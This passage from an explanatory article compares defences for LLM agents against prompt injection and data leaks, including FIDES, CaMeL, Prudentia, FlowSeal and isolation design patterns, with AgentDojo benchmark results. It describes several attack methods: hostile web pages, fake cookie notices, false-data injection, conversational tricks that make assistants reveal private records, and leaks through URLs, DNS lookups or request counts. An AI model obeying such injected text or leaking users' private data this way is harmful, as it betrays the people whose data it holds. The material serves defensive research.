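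The guarantee depends on correct labels and policies, tools that do only what their descriptions state, and user messages and system instructions that come from someone trustworthy. To prove it, Costa and colleagues also assume that a model always gives the same response to the same input.

They tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. The attacks used the names of the available tools to make the injected instructions more convincing. The table gives results with GPT-4o, averaged over five runs. The attack counts leave out cases the benchmark wrongly scored as successes, and the completion rates come from runs without attacks.

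| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed, and hiding data in variables recovered part of that loss. On average, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with checks. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it acts, used the variables better, leading the basic agent with checks by 16 percentage points.

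Some of the failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. The manager's comparison is easier to protect because the same sequence of searches and calculations works whatever the spreadsheet contains.

In the experiment, though, Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data, not for private data, and relied on the policies to prevent secrecy violations. The results therefore don't show how well a model would analyse the spreadsheet without seeing its contents.

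### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), goes further and has the model plan the whole task before it reads anything untrusted. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, like the one in FIDES, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

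A simplified plan for the manager's comparison might be:

```
page     = fetch(industry_figures_address)
figures  = quarantined_model("extract average service", page)
averages = run_code("average service by department", staff_file)
answer   = run_code("compare", figures, averages)
```

If the page contains the attacker's instruction, only the quarantined model reads it. That model can't open the spreadsheet or request another page, and its output goes into the variable `figures` rather than back to the privileged model. It could return a false industry average, but it couldn't add a step to the plan.

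A fixed plan doesn't protect the values that pass through it. Suppose a badly written plan gives the quarantined model both the web page and the staff averages, asks it for a link to more figures, and fetches that link. The attacker's text could get the model to add a private average to the address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with "capabilities" that record its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the arguments and their capabilities. Here it would deny the fetch, because the link depends on data that only the manager may read.

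CaMeL thus prevents untrusted text from changing which steps the plan contains, and its policies restrict where each value can go. Like FIDES, CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so it wouldn't protect a manager who pasted in a hostile prompt. It also needs correct policies and a planner that can anticipate the task. FIDES chooses one step at a time and can look inside a variable when it has to, but its context then gets a stricter label.

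Two later papers used AgentDojo to compare CaMeL with systems they introduced. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks. It completed 195 of the 629 tasks under attack (31%) and 29 of the 97 tasks without one (30%), while SecureClaw completed 356 and 59. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL with its policies on let through 0.4% of attacks on average and completed 37% of tasks under attack and 40% without. Both papers were presenting a competing system, so their comparisons may be biased against CaMeL, but in both tests it stopped almost every attack and left more than half of the tasks undone.

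AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to give the agent new instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that supply false data instead, with GPT-5.2 as the model. CaMeL's normal policies let 23.1% of them succeed, so a perfect score against injected instructions does not guarantee protection against false data. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks information that flows through the plan's decisions, blocked all of them.

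Planning ahead is also harder for an agent that has to find its way around websites. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and other surprises. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add steps, but they could influence which of the planned steps the agent took. For example, a fake cookie notice could get the agent to click an advertisement that led to the attacker's site. The adapted system left out CaMeL's data policies, partly because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

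### Fewer interruptions for the user

Judged by completion rates alone, tracking seems to make agents less useful, but Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison is unfair. That comparison sets a protected agent working entirely alone against an unprotected one that, in practice, would have to ask a person before every action that could do harm. They also counted those approvals.

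With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Adding labels and policy checks cut this to 32, because the agent asked for approval only when a call broke the policy. FIDES needed 19. Without approvals, the basic agent could complete 24% of the tasks, compared with 50% for FIDES.

Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that shows the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Prudentia completed 59% of tasks without approvals. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data once, rather than approve each action that follows. For example, if an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email instead of approving ten calls.

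These are counts of policy violations in simulated tasks, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve the right calls and stop the wrong ones. But the result weakens the objection that tracking is impractical.

### Simpler designs

A provider can get some of this protection without labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it.

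| Design | How it works | In the manager's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never sees the results | Too limited to make the comparison |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any results | A hostile page can't add a web request but may change the address in a planned one |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Each web page yields only a number |
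| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted text only through variables | The main model never reads the attacker's page |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and other models | CaMeL's approach |
| Context minimisation | The application removes text from the context once the model no longer needs it | The application could remove printed rows before the next search, but anything the model had written about them might remain |

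Two of the paper's case studies resemble a chatbot with both a sandbox and a browsing tool. In one, an agent queries a company's databases and analyses the results with Python. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend running the Python in a sandbox, but note that data can still leak through the returned analysis. They also suggest hiding the query results from the model that writes the code, so that text in the database can't influence it. But then the model can't check whether the results answer the question, and try again if they don't.

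In the other example, a programming agent reads documentation from the web. The safest design considered has a quarantined model convert each page into a strict format, with limits such as 30 characters for a function name. The main model never receives the rest of the page.

The second design would suit the manager's comparison. A quarantined model could read each page and return only an occupation from a fixed list and a number of years. An attacker could still falsify the number, but would struggle to fit an instruction into it. This design is much easier to build than FIDES and works well for a tool that does one job. It suits a general chatbot less well because nobody can write a strict format in advance for every question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for particular applications.

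These designs mainly keep the attacker's instructions away from the model. They don't stop the model from mistakenly putting an employee's identity number in a search query, so a provider that uses one of these designs still needs a secrecy check on outgoing requests.

### Why every outbound call must pass one checkpoint

The check works only if all outgoing data passes through it. Besides the browsing tool, the manager's chatbot can send data through search queries, connected apps, images in its answers and link previews. A label on the identity number doesn't protect it if the chat window loads an image without checking the label.

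In the version Costa and colleagues tested, FIDES checks tool calls and treats the reply to the user as harmless. They note that a developer can extend the check to every action, including the reply. The paper on data injection similarly extended CaMeL's policies to the final answer.

The checks also have to share one set of labels. Suppose a provider uses one agent to analyse files and another to browse, and protects each with its own copy of CaMeL. If the file agent sends the browsing agent an ordinary text message, the browsing agent's copy may treat it as a trusted, public request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the whole system, because an injection that one agent reads can influence what another does. McCullough found the same weakness in connected machines in the 1980s.

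The checkpoint must also be outside the model. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that were told to ask for consent before disclosing private data. The attackers could talk to the assistant and used no prompt injection. One invited the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document, so the assistant never recognised a request for information. Another asked it to clean up a list that mixed real and invented records, and the entries it refused to delete showed which were real.

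Shim and colleagues' own system, FlowSeal, intercepts every call that writes or shares data, whether or not the model has identified a privacy risk. It cut the leak rate in the shared-document attack from 52.2% to 0.5%, and kept it between 0% and 3.3% across all the attacks tested. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. The tests excluded prompt injection, so these rates don't apply to the attacker's web page. There is still reason to put the check outside the model in that case, because an attacker who can influence the model's judgement can also influence any check that relies on it.

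A sandbox still needs its network block when a checkpoint inspects tool calls, because a program can leak a number through a name lookup without making a tool call. The block forces the program's output back through the application, where the software can label it. The checkpoint is needed too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still send private data in a plausible message, which only a check on the data themselves would catch.

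### Code that mixes sources

Denning and Denning could follow data through a conventional program by examining its statements. A chatbot's sandbox runs new code each time, often with large libraries, and usually returns only text. If one program reads both the staff spreadsheet and a table of industry figures, software outside the sandbox can't determine which input a printed number came from.

Costa and colleagues use a worst-case rule, in which a tool's output takes on the labels of the call, its arguments and everything the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have written gets the same label. If the sandbox contains the spreadsheet, a program's output is labeled private even if the program prints only the industry average. Files it saves are labeled private too, so saving data to a file and reading it with a later program doesn't remove the label.

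The program shouldn't label its own output, because it could mark the finance director's number as public, either by mistake or because an injected instruction shaped the code. A provider can instead use two separate sandboxes. The first would process web data without access to the spreadsheet, so its output would stay labeled public. The second would contain the spreadsheet and could receive the processed web data, but everything it returned would be labeled private. This takes some computing power but no analysis of the code, so it's probably the most practical answer for a chatbot.

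### Releasing data on purpose

The manager may want to send one employee's licence number to the official register. The secrecy policy would block this because the register isn't among the spreadsheet's permitted readers. Sending the number would require an authorised exception, which computer scientists call "declassification".

Kolluri and colleagues allow a tool to send private data if either the recipients may read the data or nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. Under this rule, the licence check would go through without a warning, because the manager asked for it and the model had read nothing hostile. An attacker's web page couldn't trigger the release. But the rule would also let the model put an identity number in a search query by mistake. If the manager had copied a hostile prompt from the internet, it would count as trusted and the theft would succeed. For a file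 like this one, a provider should apply the secrecy policy even to trusted decisions and make exceptions case by case.

Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting the user declassify data in general, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. Prudentia instead prompts the user about the particular call. The researchers suggest that the prompt could show the data's labels and origin, so the manager could recognise a value from the identity column even if a program had disguised it. They left the design of the dialog to later work.

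FIDES can also decide whether to release an answer based on how much information it can hold. A policy might accept a yes-or-no answer but refuse free text, because a yes-or-no answer holds at most one bit. This works well for a single question, such as whether any licence has expired. But about 30 yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal an identity number, so the software would also have to limit the number of answers from each file.

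FlowSeal leaves the decision to a separate model, which compares the protected records with the text the assistant is about to send. This model doesn't see the conversation, so an attacker can't use the conversation to persuade it. However, it might not recognise an identity number that a program had rewritten as five characters, so it is better suited to judging whether a summary reveals too much than to stopping a disguised number.

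### Timing and the number of requests

Labels follow data into the arguments of a tool call, but information can also leak through whether and when a call happens. Suppose the manager asks the chatbot to look up the renewal rules for each employee whose licence has expired, and the plan fetches the same public page once for each:

```
for employee in staff_file:
    if employee.licence_expired:
        fetch(renewal_rules_address)
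```

The website's log shows how many licences have expired, but a check on the address alone would miss this leak because the address contains nothing private. CaMeL's strict mode, which is meant for such cases, would refuse the fetch because it treats a call as dependent on whatever data decided whether the call would run. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which doesn't cover this leak.

Costa and colleagues did not aim for noninterference because they considered it too restrictive. In their system, it would mean banning any call with public effects after a tool had read private data. They also leave out timing. The time between two web requests might depend on how long the sandbox took to process the file in between, and neither web address would show this.

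An attacker would find these leaks harder to use than a leak through a web address. With CaMeL, the attacker can't write the plan, so they have to wait for one whose requests happen to depend on something valuable. A count of expired licences is also worth much less than an identity number. Most offices could reasonably accept the risk, but one that handles medical records might not.

The provider can often avoid the problem by changing the order of the steps. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks every path a CaMeL plan could take before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns it to the planner so that the planner can revise the plan. A provider could add a rule that no web request may follow the opening of a private file. The planner would then move the search for industry figures to the start, without the manager having to arrange it. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops,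 it may reject some safe plans.

Reordering can't help with the licence check, because that request has to contain data from the file. The manager can either approve the request and the data it reveals, or check the licence by hand.
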